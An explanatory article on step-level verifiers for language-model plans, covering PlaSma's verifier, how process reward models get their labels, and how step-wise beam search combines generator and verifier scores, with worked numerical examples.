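# Step-level verifiers for language-model plans

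## Why a plan is checked one step at a time

A step-level verifier is a model that scores the steps of a plan while a language model, the generator, is still writing it. A plan here is an ordered list of short instructions for reaching a goal. For the goal "see a movie", the first steps might be to look up the showings and choose a film. The verifier reads the goal, the steps already kept (the plan-so-far) and one proposed next step (a candidate step), and returns a validity score between 0 and 1 for how acceptable the candidate is. A search procedure then drops the weak candidates before the generator continues. Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023) developed this method for everyday errands and chores in *PLASMA*. They intended their system, PlaSma, to make small, cheap language models plan about as well as very large ones.

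### How a language model writes a plan

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It gets this ability from a very plain exercise: as Xiao and Zhu explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026), training consists of predicting masked or future words in a huge amount of text. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these single predictions:

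P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

When the text is a plan, each prediction depends partly on the goal and the earlier steps. PlaSma trained its generators further on plans written by a larger model, but the objective was still to make the next token likely. That objective has no term for steps, so training penalises a misplaced step only to the extent that its words are unlikely there, and the words of a bad step may still be likely.

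Brahman and colleagues illustrate this with a plan in which the generator proposes "write a check" as the third step, too early, and with fairly high confidence, because "check" goes with "sales price" in ordinary text. The scores in their drawing are made up to explain the mechanism, not measured. Real output can look worse. For the goal "brush all teeth", a PlaSma generator with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) wrote "Get toothbrush" six times in a row, followed by "Brush all teeth". Presumably a line that has just appeared is likely to appear again. A version with 11 billion parameters wrote a similar plan for putting on a baseball jersey, in which the person puts one on, takes it off, and has reached a fourth jersey by the end.

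With a step verifier, the 770-million-parameter model wrote steps for fetching the toothbrush, fetching toothpaste and putting the paste on the brush. The next step, "Grab toothbrush", was unnecessary because the person would already be holding it, but they could still follow the plan.

### Three moments for a check

One could let the generator finish and judge the whole plan, judge each step as it appears, or judge each word.

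The simplest way to check a plan is to wait until it is finished: the generator writes several complete plans, a verifier gives each a single score, and the highest-scoring plan is chosen. In work on mathematical reasoning, this kind of verifier is called an outcome reward model, and one that scores the intermediate steps is called a process reward model, or PRM. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats these as the two canonical designs. An outcome check covers the full plan, but by then the generator has written every word of a plan that may have gone wrong at the second step, and a single low score doesn't show where. Feedback on steps can locate the error, even when, as *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out, a solution goes wrong in the middle and still reaches the right answer. Everyday plans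 are also harder to check at the end because something like "brush all teeth" has no final answer to compare with a key, as a maths problem does.

Checking each word is too fine-grained, because "write" is neither a good nor a bad thing to do until the rest of the phrase is there. It can also take a lot of computation. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) note in *GeDi* that an ordinary classifier would have to run once for every possible next token, and typical vocabularies hold more than 20,000. Their method avoids this, but it requires a special kind of scoring model and access to the generator's probabilities for individual tokens.

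A step is about the smallest piece of a plan that a reader could call sensible or silly, which makes it a natural unit to check. But a valid step can still lead somewhere poor, so the value of an unfinished plan depends partly on how it can continue. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) warns that typical reward models may overlook this when they score incomplete solutions.

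Methods for scoring text as it is generated predate PlaSma. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a small classifier to read an unfinished text and predict whether the finished one would have a desired property, such as formality. They multiplied that prediction by the generator's own probability for each of the 200 likeliest next tokens, which favoured tokens likely to lead to the property. GeDi, which appeared at a conference the same year, used a model of 345 million parameters to steer one of 1.5 billion away from toxic text. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) scored actions instead of words for their robot planner, SayCan. They multiplied a language model's probability for each action by a learned estimate of the robot's chance of carrying it out from its current state, because a language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum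 cleaner even when the robot has none available. In mathematics, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a PRM on 800,000 human labels for single steps and used it to pick correct solutions for 78% of a set of competition problems. However, their PRM ranked finished solutions and did not prune any during generation. Brahman and colleagues see their own method as closest to FUDGE and GeDi, except that it checks each step rather than each word.

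### Why an early mistake spoils later steps

Plans are checked one step at a time partly because a modest improvement in the accuracy of single steps, which a verifier offers, lets a plan run much longer without an error. Suppose each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and no wrong step is ever repaired. Then a plan of t steps is right throughout with probability p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step and 69 at 99%.

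Sinha and colleagues show that both assumptions are false. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Then they changed the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. The more errors the record held, the worse the models did at turn 100, and this was true of very large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and attribute it to the training objective, because a model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue error-ridden text with more errors. The difficulty of each step also seems to matter. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models remained reliable when they only had to add one to a counter at each turn, where they had failed at the running total.

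Thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, showed little self-conditioning in the running-total test. Early errors can still lower their accuracy, as Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They took correct conclusions written by two thinking models, changed the answer in the text by 1 or by 10, and gave the text back to each model as the first step of its own reasoning. When the altered text replaced the original, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% in one model and from 71.4% to 37.0% in the other.

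The two results are probably consistent. In the running-total test, the models started new reasoning at every turn, and Sinha and colleagues noticed that this reasoning did not refer back to old answers. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, the error was in the reasoning that the model was continuing, which more closely resembles a half-written plan.

It is less clear how far this holds for the best current models. On a set of 53 problems with genuinely faulty first steps, most of the models Liao and colleagues tried lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, but the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. The test also requires a model that researchers can run themselves, because the makers of closed models generally don't let outsiders write into the reasoning.

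Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, split a small model's attempts at competition problems into segments and had a stronger model, with human quality control, label each segment valid or invalid. Over 85% of the changes from valid to invalid occurred in the first 30% of the text. Mistakes may appear this early partly because their position was measured as a fraction of the whole attempt, and failed attempts continue long after the mistake.

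In 43.5% of the failed attempts, exactly one segment was invalid, and everything after it followed properly from a wrong premise. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a geometry problem in which a model wrongly assumed that certain points lay on one circle, then worked on the consequences for the rest of the attempt. Timing therefore matters for a step verifier, because it judges each candidate step against the plan so far. Once a bad step is part of that plan, the steps that build on it may look fine.

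Restarting a failed attempt from an earlier point helps if the point is early enough. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut failed attempts at ten evenly spaced points and let the model finish 16 times from each. In the examples they show, restarts from early cuts often reached the right answer, but beyond some point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. Zhu and colleagues restarted from the last valid segment and rescued a little over 20% of the failures. That is a substantial share, but in most cases removing the first visibly wrong step was not enough. Most of this evidence comes from sums and competition maths, but Sinha and colleagues also found that self-conditioning was a significant cause of failure in agents (models that act over many turns) on more realistic benchmarks such as ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (online shopping).

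### What a check in the middle can save

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit of frequent checking with a monkey typing at random from an alphabet of A characters. If a perfect verifier checks the text after every g characters, the expected number of attempts grows as A^g. For a ten-letter word in a 26-letter alphabet, checking only at the end takes about 141 trillion attempts, while checking after each letter takes about 260 keystrokes. The real savings are smaller because generators do far better than random typing and verifiers are far from perfect.

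The savings can still be large. Liao and colleagues had four thinking models begin each problem 64 times, scored the first 512 tokens of every attempt with a PRM, dropped the worst 48 and let the other 16 finish. A majority vote among the 16 was about as accurate as a vote among all 64 and used less than 30% of the tokens, counting the discarded openings. Openings of 256 tokens worked less well, which is another reason not to judge text in very small pieces. They probably gave the PRM too little information.

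Checks take computation too, and more frequent checks are not always better. Chen and colleagues tried intervals between checking every step and checking only at the end. On one benchmark, a strong maths generator did best with a check every third step, and it matched the accuracy of step-by-step checking with roughly a quarter of the computation. A weaker, general-purpose generator needed a check at every step on the same benchmark. PlaSma's small models look more like the weaker generator, so checking every step was a reasonable choice for them.

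### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A step verifier is a classifier, meaning a model that sorts its inputs into classes, here valid and invalid steps. It can go wrong in two ways. A false accept is a bad step that it scores as good, and a false reject is a good step that it scores as bad. Take an invented verifier and 200 candidate steps, half of them good:

| | Scored as good | Scored as bad |
|---|---|---|
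| 100 good steps | 80 | 20 (false rejects) |
| 100 bad steps | 25 (false accepts) | 75 |

Precision is the share of accepted steps that are good, which is 80 out of 105, or 76%. Recall is the share of good steps that the verifier accepts, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 78%.

That is also the F1 score that Brahman and colleagues report for PlaSma's verifier on examples held back from training. Verifiers with the same F1 score can make different errors. A lenient verifier that accepts 95 of the good steps and 49 of the bad ones has an F1 of 78%, and so does a strict one that accepts 68 and 6. Precision also depends on the mix of candidates. If the verifier in the table is given 100 good steps and 900 bad ones, it will accept 80 good steps and 225 bad ones, so about three in four accepted steps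 will be bad.

When a verifier rejects a good step, the search can often fall back on another good candidate, if the generator has proposed one. But a bad step that the verifier accepts becomes part of the plan, and the generator builds the next step on it.

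## How a step verifier is trained

A step verifier learns from labelled examples, each made up of a goal, the plan so far, a next step and a verdict on that step. Any sensible plan supplies plenty of good steps, but bad ones are scarcer because people seldom write down a plan with the mistakes left in. Brahman and colleagues created bad steps by automatically damaging good plans. Verifiers for mathematics mostly use labels from other sources. The source of the labels affects the cost of labelling and determines what a high score means.

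### Good steps from human-written plans

For *proScript*, Sakaguchi, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had already collected suitable plans from paid crowd workers. Each worker wrote five to seven essential events for a goal such as baking a cake, then sorted them. Workers could leave two events unordered if either could come first, as with gathering the ingredients and turning on the oven. Other workers sorted the same events again, and the researchers dropped the plans on which people agreed too little. That left 6,414 plans, 3,252 of them for training.

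PlaSma's verifier learned from about 3,000 of these. One of the plans that Brahman and colleagues print, lightly tidied here, is for the goal "take a shower after work":

1. Decide to take a shower after work
2. Drive home from work
3. Go to the bathroom
4. Take off clothes
5. Start the water so it gets hot
6. Take a hot shower
7. Take a shower after work

The last line repeats the goal because proScript adds the goal to every plan as its final event. Cutting the plan at each position gives the positive examples. For instance, "take off clothes" is a valid next step when the plan-so-far is steps 1 to 3, and "start the water" is valid when it is steps 1 to 4.

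### Bad steps from damaged plans

For the invalid examples, Brahman and colleagues imitated mistakes that language models often make. Reordering swaps two steps, which may be neighbours (near) or further apart (distant). Repetition offers the previous step again, or an earlier one. To imitate a missing step, the recipe picks a random step other than the one that should come next, so that the plan jumps ahead. The resulting examples are pseudo-negatives: the label "invalid" comes from the way they were made, and nobody checks it. Applied by hand to the shower plan, the recipe could give these:

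| Corruption | Plan-so-far | Next step, labelled invalid | Is it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near reordering | Steps 1–3 | Start the water | No |
| Distant reordering | Step 1 | Take a hot shower | Yes, the person is still at work |
| Near repetition | Steps 1–3 | Go to the bathroom | Yes, though a harmless one |
| Distant repetition | Steps 1–4 | Drive home from work | Yes |
| Skipped step | Steps 1–5 | Take a shower after work | No |

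Starting the water before undressing is, if anything, the better order, because the water heats up in the meantime. Skipping step 6 loses nothing either, since steps 6 and 7 describe the same shower. The recipe could also omit "decide to take a shower", which is unnecessary.

The first row has another problem. The verifier gets only the plan so far and one candidate step, so swapping steps 4 and 5 produces the same example as skipping step 4. Both give steps 1 to 3 followed by "start the water". Whether this is an error depends on whether the person undresses later, which a label on a single step can't capture.

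Harmless swaps are probably not rare. The order branches somewhere in 32.4% of proScript's training plans, and any list made from a branching plan puts at least one interchangeable pair of events side by side. An average plan has 5.45 events and therefore four or five neighbouring pairs. Even if each branching plan had only one interchangeable pair, about 7% of random swaps of neighbouring events would be harmless. The true share could be higher, because workers may not have marked every pair that can be swapped. People also disagree somewhat about order. When Sakaguchi and colleagues asked people to put scrambled events in order, the answers matched the reference with an F1 of 89%.

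Some of this noise looks avoidable. PlaSma swaps steps at random, but the proScript plans record which events must come before others, so one could keep only the swaps that break a required order. Skipped steps are perhaps a smaller problem, since the workers were asked for essential events.

### The missing off-topic step

All of these pseudo-negatives come from the same plan as the step they replace, so a step about gardening never appears in a plan for a shower. This makes the examples usefully difficult, because the verifier can't identify them by subject and has to learn something about the order of steps.

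The appendix doesn't quite match the main text of *PLASMA*, which lists topicality and fluency among the targets of the corruptions, along with order and completeness. Repetition may cover fluency, since the appendix links it to the degenerate, looping text that language models sometimes produce, but none of the three main strategies in the appendix covers topicality. There may have been others, since these three are described only as the main ones. The public code from Brahman and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because its instructions link to a trained verifier and give a command for planning with it but list no script for making the negatives.

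According to the published recipe, the verifier was not trained to reject off-topic steps. The generator is probably the main reason plans stay on topic, since it was trained on plans that suit their goals and its probabilities also count in the search.

### From labels to a score

The 3,000 plans yielded about 47,000 valid and invalid pairs, each made up of a plan so far and a next step. Brahman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, an existing language model built to analyse text rather than write it, by continuing its training on these pairs. They made up to ten passes through the data and used accuracy on a separate validation set to decide when to stop early.

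The standard penalty for training a classifier like this is the cross-entropy loss. If y is the label (1 for valid, 0 for invalid) and r is the score, one example costs

loss = −[y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r)]

A step labeled invalid has a loss of 2.3 if its score is 0.9, but only 0.22 if its score is 0.2. Over many similar examples, the average loss is lowest when the score r equals the share of them labeled "valid". If "start the water" follows "go to the bathroom" equally often as a real next step and as a pseudo-negative, the score that minimizes the loss is 0.5, even though the step is fine every time.

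PlaSma's validity score therefore estimates how likely a step is to be the original continuation of a human-written plan rather than a corrupted one. This is a good substitute for validity when the corruptions create real mistakes, but otherwise it penalises steps for being in an unusual place.

The F1 score of 78% on held-out data also calls for caution. If the test pairs came from the same recipe, which seems likely, a verifier gets a lower score for accepting a harmless swap, so a perfect score would not be desirable. A verifier that accepted everything would have an F1 of 67% if half the pairs were valid. The verifier clearly learned something about order and repetition, but the 78% does not measure how often it is right about the steps that a generator actually writes.

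The recipe is attractive because it needs good plans but no step labels. Brahman and colleagues reused it for VirtualHome, a simulated household, with only about 4,000 examples from that setting.

### The critic that filtered whole plans

PlaSma has another RoBERTa-Large classifier that is easy to confuse with the verifier. Brahman and colleagues call it a critic. They used a version of GPT-3, an older large language model, to write about 140,000 plans as training data for their small generators. Many of these plans were poor, and the critic filtered those out before the generators were trained.

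Its labels came from crowd workers, who rated 13,000 plans for topic, order, completeness and whether the goal was achievable. Three workers judged each plan on a five-point scale, which Brahman and colleagues reduced to a yes or a no. A plan counted as valid if its average was above 0.25 for topic, order and achievability and at least 0.65 for completeness. With three votes, a single yes was enough for a plan's order to pass, while completeness needed two. The filter's standard for order was thus rather lenient, which may be one reason the generators needed a verifier to check order.

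The critic kept 57,794 plans, around 41%, with a precision of 74%, so about a quarter of the plans used to train the generators were still invalid by the workers' standard. Unlike the verifier, the critic was trained on human judgements of topicality. But it judged complete plans, so its labels could not identify which step was at fault.

### Labels from people

People can also label each step. For PRM800K, the 800,000 step labels used to train their mathematical verifier, Lightman and colleagues gave labellers three options. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to check. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative. The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route.

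Before starting, the labelers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 trial questions. That is a fairly low bar for mathematics, which suggests that even careful people will differ over what counts as a bad step.

Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as good when they used the verifier. This worked slightly better than counting them as bad (78.2% of problems solved against 77.4%, with step scores multiplied together). The score then estimates the probability that a person would find nothing wrong with the step, but not whether the step was worth taking.

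They also chose mostly to label solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current verifier had rated highly, because each was likely to contain a mistake the verifier had missed. Between rounds of labelling, they retrained the verifier and picked new solutions. In a smaller simulation, with a large verifier replacing the human labellers, choosing solutions in a similar way needed about 2.6 times less data than choosing them at random. PlaSma's corruptions, by contrast, don't depend on what the verifier already gets right.

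Human labels can also differ in how they treat the steps after a mistake. Lightman and colleagues had labellers stop at the first negative step in most of the data. *AutoPRM* (2024) followed an older convention in which the annotator marks the first significant error and every later step also counts as incorrect. A verifier trained that way learns to judge whether the solution is still sound, so it gives a reasonable step a low score if an earlier step was bad. This is useful for deciding when to drop a plan, but confusing when trying to find the step that went wrong.

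### Labels from attempts to finish

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with automatic ones. It cut a solution after a given step and had a language model, the completer, finish it several times. It defined the step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer and estimated it from these continuations. The "soft" rule labels a step with the share of continuations that succeed, while the "hard" rule labels it good if at least one does. *Math-Shepherd* used eight continuations per step and trained its main verifiers with the hard rule, largely because that rule fits the ordinary training procedure for language models.

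The hard rule tends to label bad steps as good. If a continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from a mistake, the chance that at least one out of N does so is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% for four continuations and 57% for eight. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that the hard rule matched their labels 86% of the time with four continuations, but less often with more, because of false positives. Soft labels moved steadily closer to the human labels as continuations were added. Even so, verifiers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

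The label also depends on the completer. Larger completers gave better labels, and completers that had not been trained on the questions gave worse ones. A sound step will look bad if the problem is too hard for the completer, because none of the completions from that step succeed.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation by using binary search to find the first error instead of testing every step. The completer starts from the middle of the solution. If any continuation succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. It then splits that half in the same way, so a 16-step solution needs about four rounds of continuations instead of 16. The method relies on mistakes being hard to recover from, because if the completer recovers even once from a mistake in the first half, the search moves to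 the wrong half.

None of this transfers easily to PlaSma's errands and chores, because the method needs a final answer that a program can check.

### Labels from a language model

A language model can also judge steps directly, following instructions much like those for human labellers. *VersaPRM* (2025) has the model label each step as good, "OK" or bad. An "OK" step is correct but redundant or only partly helpful. A good step may head in the wrong direction, as long as the approach is logical. A step that would take a lot of effort to check counts as bad, so a low score can mean that a step is either wrong or hard to verify.

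The reliability of such labels depends on the question being judged. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for documents and answers questions from them. In a human check of 50 examples, 84% of the step labels matched the human judgment. Another check compared the labels with those of a frontier model, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the question was whether a thought added anything useful. Everyday plans raise this kind of question very often, so there will probably be more disagreement about their labels than about labels for arithmetic.

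A model's step labels are more accurate when they combine repeated judgements. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They then labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the result. The vote agreed with their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. However, voting can't correct a misunderstanding that the model has in every check.

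Rahman and colleagues also found that their verifier did slightly worse when the labelling model was given the correct answer. The labelling model tended to pass flawed steps in solutions that reached that answer and fail sound steps in solutions that didn't. Lightman and colleagues gave human labellers the final answer to help them notice their own misunderstandings, but it may have swayed them in the same way.

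*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares verifiers trained on labels from people, from a language model and from continuations. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step of a solution, the verifier trained on human labels did best, despite having the smallest training set (264,000 examples). The one trained on the language model's labels (860,000 examples) came second, and the one trained on continuation labels came last, despite having the largest set. But when the verifiers had to pick the best of eight finished solutions, the one trained on continuation labels beat the one trained on human labels.

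That reversal makes sense if one score estimates the chance of success, which suits choosing an answer, and the other estimates correctness, which suits finding a mistake. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their verifier chose better solutions than one trained on PRM800K, but they attributed this to their training set being four times as large and to PRM800K's solutions coming from a generator unlike the ones they were testing. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

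Labels can also come from a formal planner that computes them, or from a model that writes bad steps designed to fool the verifier.

### Verifiers that write before they score

The verifiers described so far produce a number directly from the text. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier, ThinkPRM, that first writes out its reasoning about each step and then labels the step correct or incorrect. The probability the model assigns to the word "correct" can serve as the score.

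Models that already reason at length can check steps without extra training, but not very reliably. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words in the instructions could shift scores on the harder parts of ProcessBench by 3 or 4 points. Some models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the given solution, and others repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit.

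A small amount of training mostly fixed this. Khalifa and colleagues had a reasoning model write many checks of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 in which every verdict matched the human label and the text was not too long. Those checks cover only about 8,000 step labels. A ThinkPRM with 14 billion parameters, trained on them, beat a conventional verifier built on the same model and trained on all of PRM800K by up to 8 points on ProcessBench.

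The comparison makes ThinkPRM look slightly better than it is, because ThinkPRM typically writes between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens per check and the conventional verifier writes none. These tokens add up in a search that scores dozens of candidate steps. The filter tested only the verdicts, so some of the 1,000 checks may reach the right verdict for a bad reason, as Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge.

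A verifier's score reflects what its training labels measure, even when the verifier writes out its reasoning. ThinkPRM was trained to match PRM800K's labels, which concern correctness, so its score does too. *StepWiser* (2025) also trains a judge that reasons in writing, but its labels come from continuations, so its verdicts reflect the chance of success.

### Correct, promising or useful

Three meanings have now come up, besides PlaSma's resemblance to a human-written plan. A score can estimate whether a step is correct. It can estimate the chance of success from this point on, which *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) writes as

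q_t = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

A step's score can measure q_t, the chance of reaching a correct answer given the solution up to and including step t. Because q_t depends on all the steps so far, a step that adds little can still score high if the earlier steps were good. A score can instead measure progress, the change in that chance from the previous step, q_t − q_(t−1).

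*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues for the last of these. In its view, correctness is the wrong target because a model may need some trivial or repetitive steps to reach an answer, and the chance of success is also misleading because a strong model can succeed after almost any step, so even trivial steps get credit. Taking the difference removes that credit. The paper recommends estimating the chances with a different model from the one writing the steps, but the choice needs care, because a model that always succeeded would show no progress at any step.

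An early phase of the work on PRM800K offers some support for considering progress when judging a step. In that phase, Lightman and colleagues extended solutions one step at a time from a step that labellers had marked positive, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were each reasonable but hardly moved towards an answer.

Labeling a step by its progress requires a threshold for how much progress is enough. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels a step good if the success rate of its continuations is high enough relative to the rate before the step. For the first step, or when the earlier rate was zero, there is no basis for comparison, so the success rate must be at least 50%. Human checkers changed 46 of 450 labels, or about 10%.

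The same step can be good under one of these meanings and invalid under another. For example, one of PlaSma's generators wrote an unnecessary "Grab toothbrush" step after the toothpaste was already on the brush. Under PRM800K's rules, the step would probably be neutral and therefore count as good. Its chance of success is high because the person is still very likely to end up with clean teeth, but its progress is about zero. Under PlaSma's own recipe, it would be invalid because it resembles a distant repetition of "Get toothbrush".

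In mathematics, a correct step can have almost no chance of leading to a correct answer. Lightman and colleagues show a solution to a trigonometry problem that their generator solved in only 0.1% of attempts. The solution begins by noting that 100 degrees is not a special angle, so some identities will be needed. This is true but so obvious that it can hardly have improved the odds. If the odds stayed at 0.1%, all eight continuations from this step would fail more than 99% of the time, and Math-Shepherd's hard rule would then label the step bad.

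The opposite can happen in an easy problem. In another example from the paper, 20 students score 80 on a test, 8 score 90 and 2 score 100, and the task is to find the average. The total is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 = 2,520, so the average is 84. The generator gets this right in 93.5% of attempts, but in one attempt it writes the correct sum and then wrongly simplifies it to 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100, which is 2,500.

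A human labeller would mark that step as wrong. But the correct sum is still in the previous line, and a continuation that goes back to it can reach 84. If one in five continuations did so, the soft label would be about 0.2 and measured progress would be steeply negative. The hard rule, however, would usually label the false step good, because there would be an 83% chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds.

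## How the scores prune a plan as it is written

A validity score affects a plan only through the search that uses it. PlaSma uses a form of beam search, a standard method for generating text with a language model. Beam search keeps several unfinished texts at once (the beam), extends them all, and then cuts the collection back to its former size. PlaSma's step-wise beam search extends each plan by a whole step at a time, rather than by one token as ordinary beam search does.

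### Step-wise beam search

The two main settings are K, the number of plans the search keeps, and N, the number of next steps it tries for each of them.

1. The generator proposes N first steps for the goal, and the search keeps the best K.
2. The generator proposes N next steps for each of the K plans, which makes K × N longer plans.
3. The verifier scores the newest step of each longer plan, and the search combines that score with the generator's own probability.
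4. The search keeps the K longer plans with the highest combined scores and deletes the others.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the beam holds K complete plans. The one with the highest combined score is the output.

Brahman and colleagues set K to 5 and N to 10, so each step after the first produces 50 candidates, of which the search keeps five. Other papers use the letters differently. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), for example, K is the total number of candidates.

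The verifier is only useful if the candidates differ. PlaSma therefore generates some with ordinary beam search, which looks for likely wordings, and others with nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, ran a similar search on an object-counting task that their generator already got right 96.7% of the time. The search added only 0.1 points. They suspect that a confident generator proposes much the same step every time.

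The published description doesn't cover plans that finish early, which presumably keep their place in the beam until the others finish. It also states no limit on length, so the search could continue for as long as the generator kept adding steps. Khalifa and colleagues, who tried four candidates per plan, stopped their search after 20 steps.

### The scoring formula

The combined score of a plan that has just gained its step number t is

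v = α · log p(steps 1 to t | goal) + (1 − α) · log r(step t | goal, steps 1 to t − 1)

Here p is the generator's probability for the whole plan so far, including the new step, and r is the verifier's validity score for the new step alone. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Brahman and colleagues normalise the generator's term for length, which normally means averaging the tokens' log-probabilities instead of summing them. Without this, every extra word would lower a plan's score. Both logarithms are at most zero, so the best plan is the one whose v is closest to zero.

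Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the scores, so at α = 0.5 candidates rank in the same order as they would by average token probability times validity score. A drop in validity therefore lowers a candidate's total much more when validity is already low. Before weighting, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 subtracts 0.12, while a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 subtracts 2.3. A validity score very close to zero almost rules a candidate out, as long as some other candidate does better.

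### One selection, worked through

Suppose the goal is "brush all teeth", the plan so far is "Get toothbrush", and the search can keep two plans. The generator has proposed three next steps. The log-probabilities (natural logs) and validity scores below are invented.

| Candidate step | Generator's log-probability | Validity score | Log of validity | v at α = 0.5 | v at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
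| Get toothbrush | −0.30 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −1.65 | −0.57 |
| Get toothpaste | −0.90 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.50 | −0.82 |
| Brush all teeth | −0.70 | 0.40 | −0.92 | −0.81 | −0.72 |

For "Get toothpaste" at α = 0.5, the sum is 0.5 × (−0.90) + 0.5 × (−0.11), or about −0.50, the best score of the three. The search keeps this step and "Brush all teeth", which ranks second, and deletes the repetition, even though the generator gave the repetition its highest score. At α = 0.9, the repetition ranks first and "Brush all teeth" second, so the search permanently deletes "Get toothpaste". Another such choice would make the plan start to resemble the one with six toothbrushes.

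Each model's influence depends on how widely its scores vary as well as on α, so an α of 0.5 does not give the two models equal influence. In this example the generator's log-probabilities span 0.6 and the logs of the validity scores span 2.9, so the verifier's scores largely determine the choice. The repetition scores highest only when α exceeds about 0.84. Between about 0.80 and 0.84, "Brush all teeth", which skips the toothpaste, scores highest.

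### How much weight to give the generator

PlaSma uses α = 0.5 for ordinary plans and 0.75 for plans under an added condition, such as taking a shower after work "if you want to take a shower at the gym". Brahman and colleagues chose from 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8, so they did not try giving the verifier more than half the weight. They don't explain why they use a larger α for plans with conditions. A likely reason is that the verifier was trained on plans without them. It may give "Drive to gym" a low score because that step would be odd in an ordinary plan for a shower at home.

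Even with a fixed α, the verifier's term affects the ranking of candidates that extend the same plan more as the plan grows. The generator's term is an average over all the words so far, and the newest step makes up about half of them at step 2 but only about a seventh at step 7. In the example, the gap of 0.6 between the most and least likely wording would shrink to about 0.17 if the same three candidates came up at step 7. Gaps in the verifier's term don't shrink this way because it covers only the new step.

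At α = 1 the verifier has no effect. Xiao and Zhu describe ordinary beam search this way, with the model's own probability serving as the verifier. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) in effect tested both ends of the scale on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. They ranked candidates either by the generator's average log-probability for the whole text, corresponding to α = 1, or by a PRM's score for the newest step, corresponding to α = 0. The search kept up to four partial solutions and tried four next steps for each.

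| Generator | Ranked by the generator: no search → four kept | Ranked by the PRM: no search → four kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

The generator's probability did not help guide the search here, and it made the results worse for two of the models. A possible reason, based on the logs, is that competing candidates often had nearly equal scores. On one biology question, the search dropped the path to the right answer because a path to a wrong one scored 0.009 higher. In 44% of the examined selections in that subject, the two best candidates were less than 0.1 apart, so the ranking was close to random.

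Xie and colleagues got a different result from mixing the generator's probability with a judge's score. They used the generator itself as the judge, rather than a separately trained verifier. They asked it in a multiple-choice question whether the new step was correct, and used the probability it gave the "correct" option as the score. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, search that weighted the two equally solved 80.2%, compared with 77.1% for search using the generator's probability alone, 74.5% for search using the judge alone, and 72.0% for a single attempt without search.

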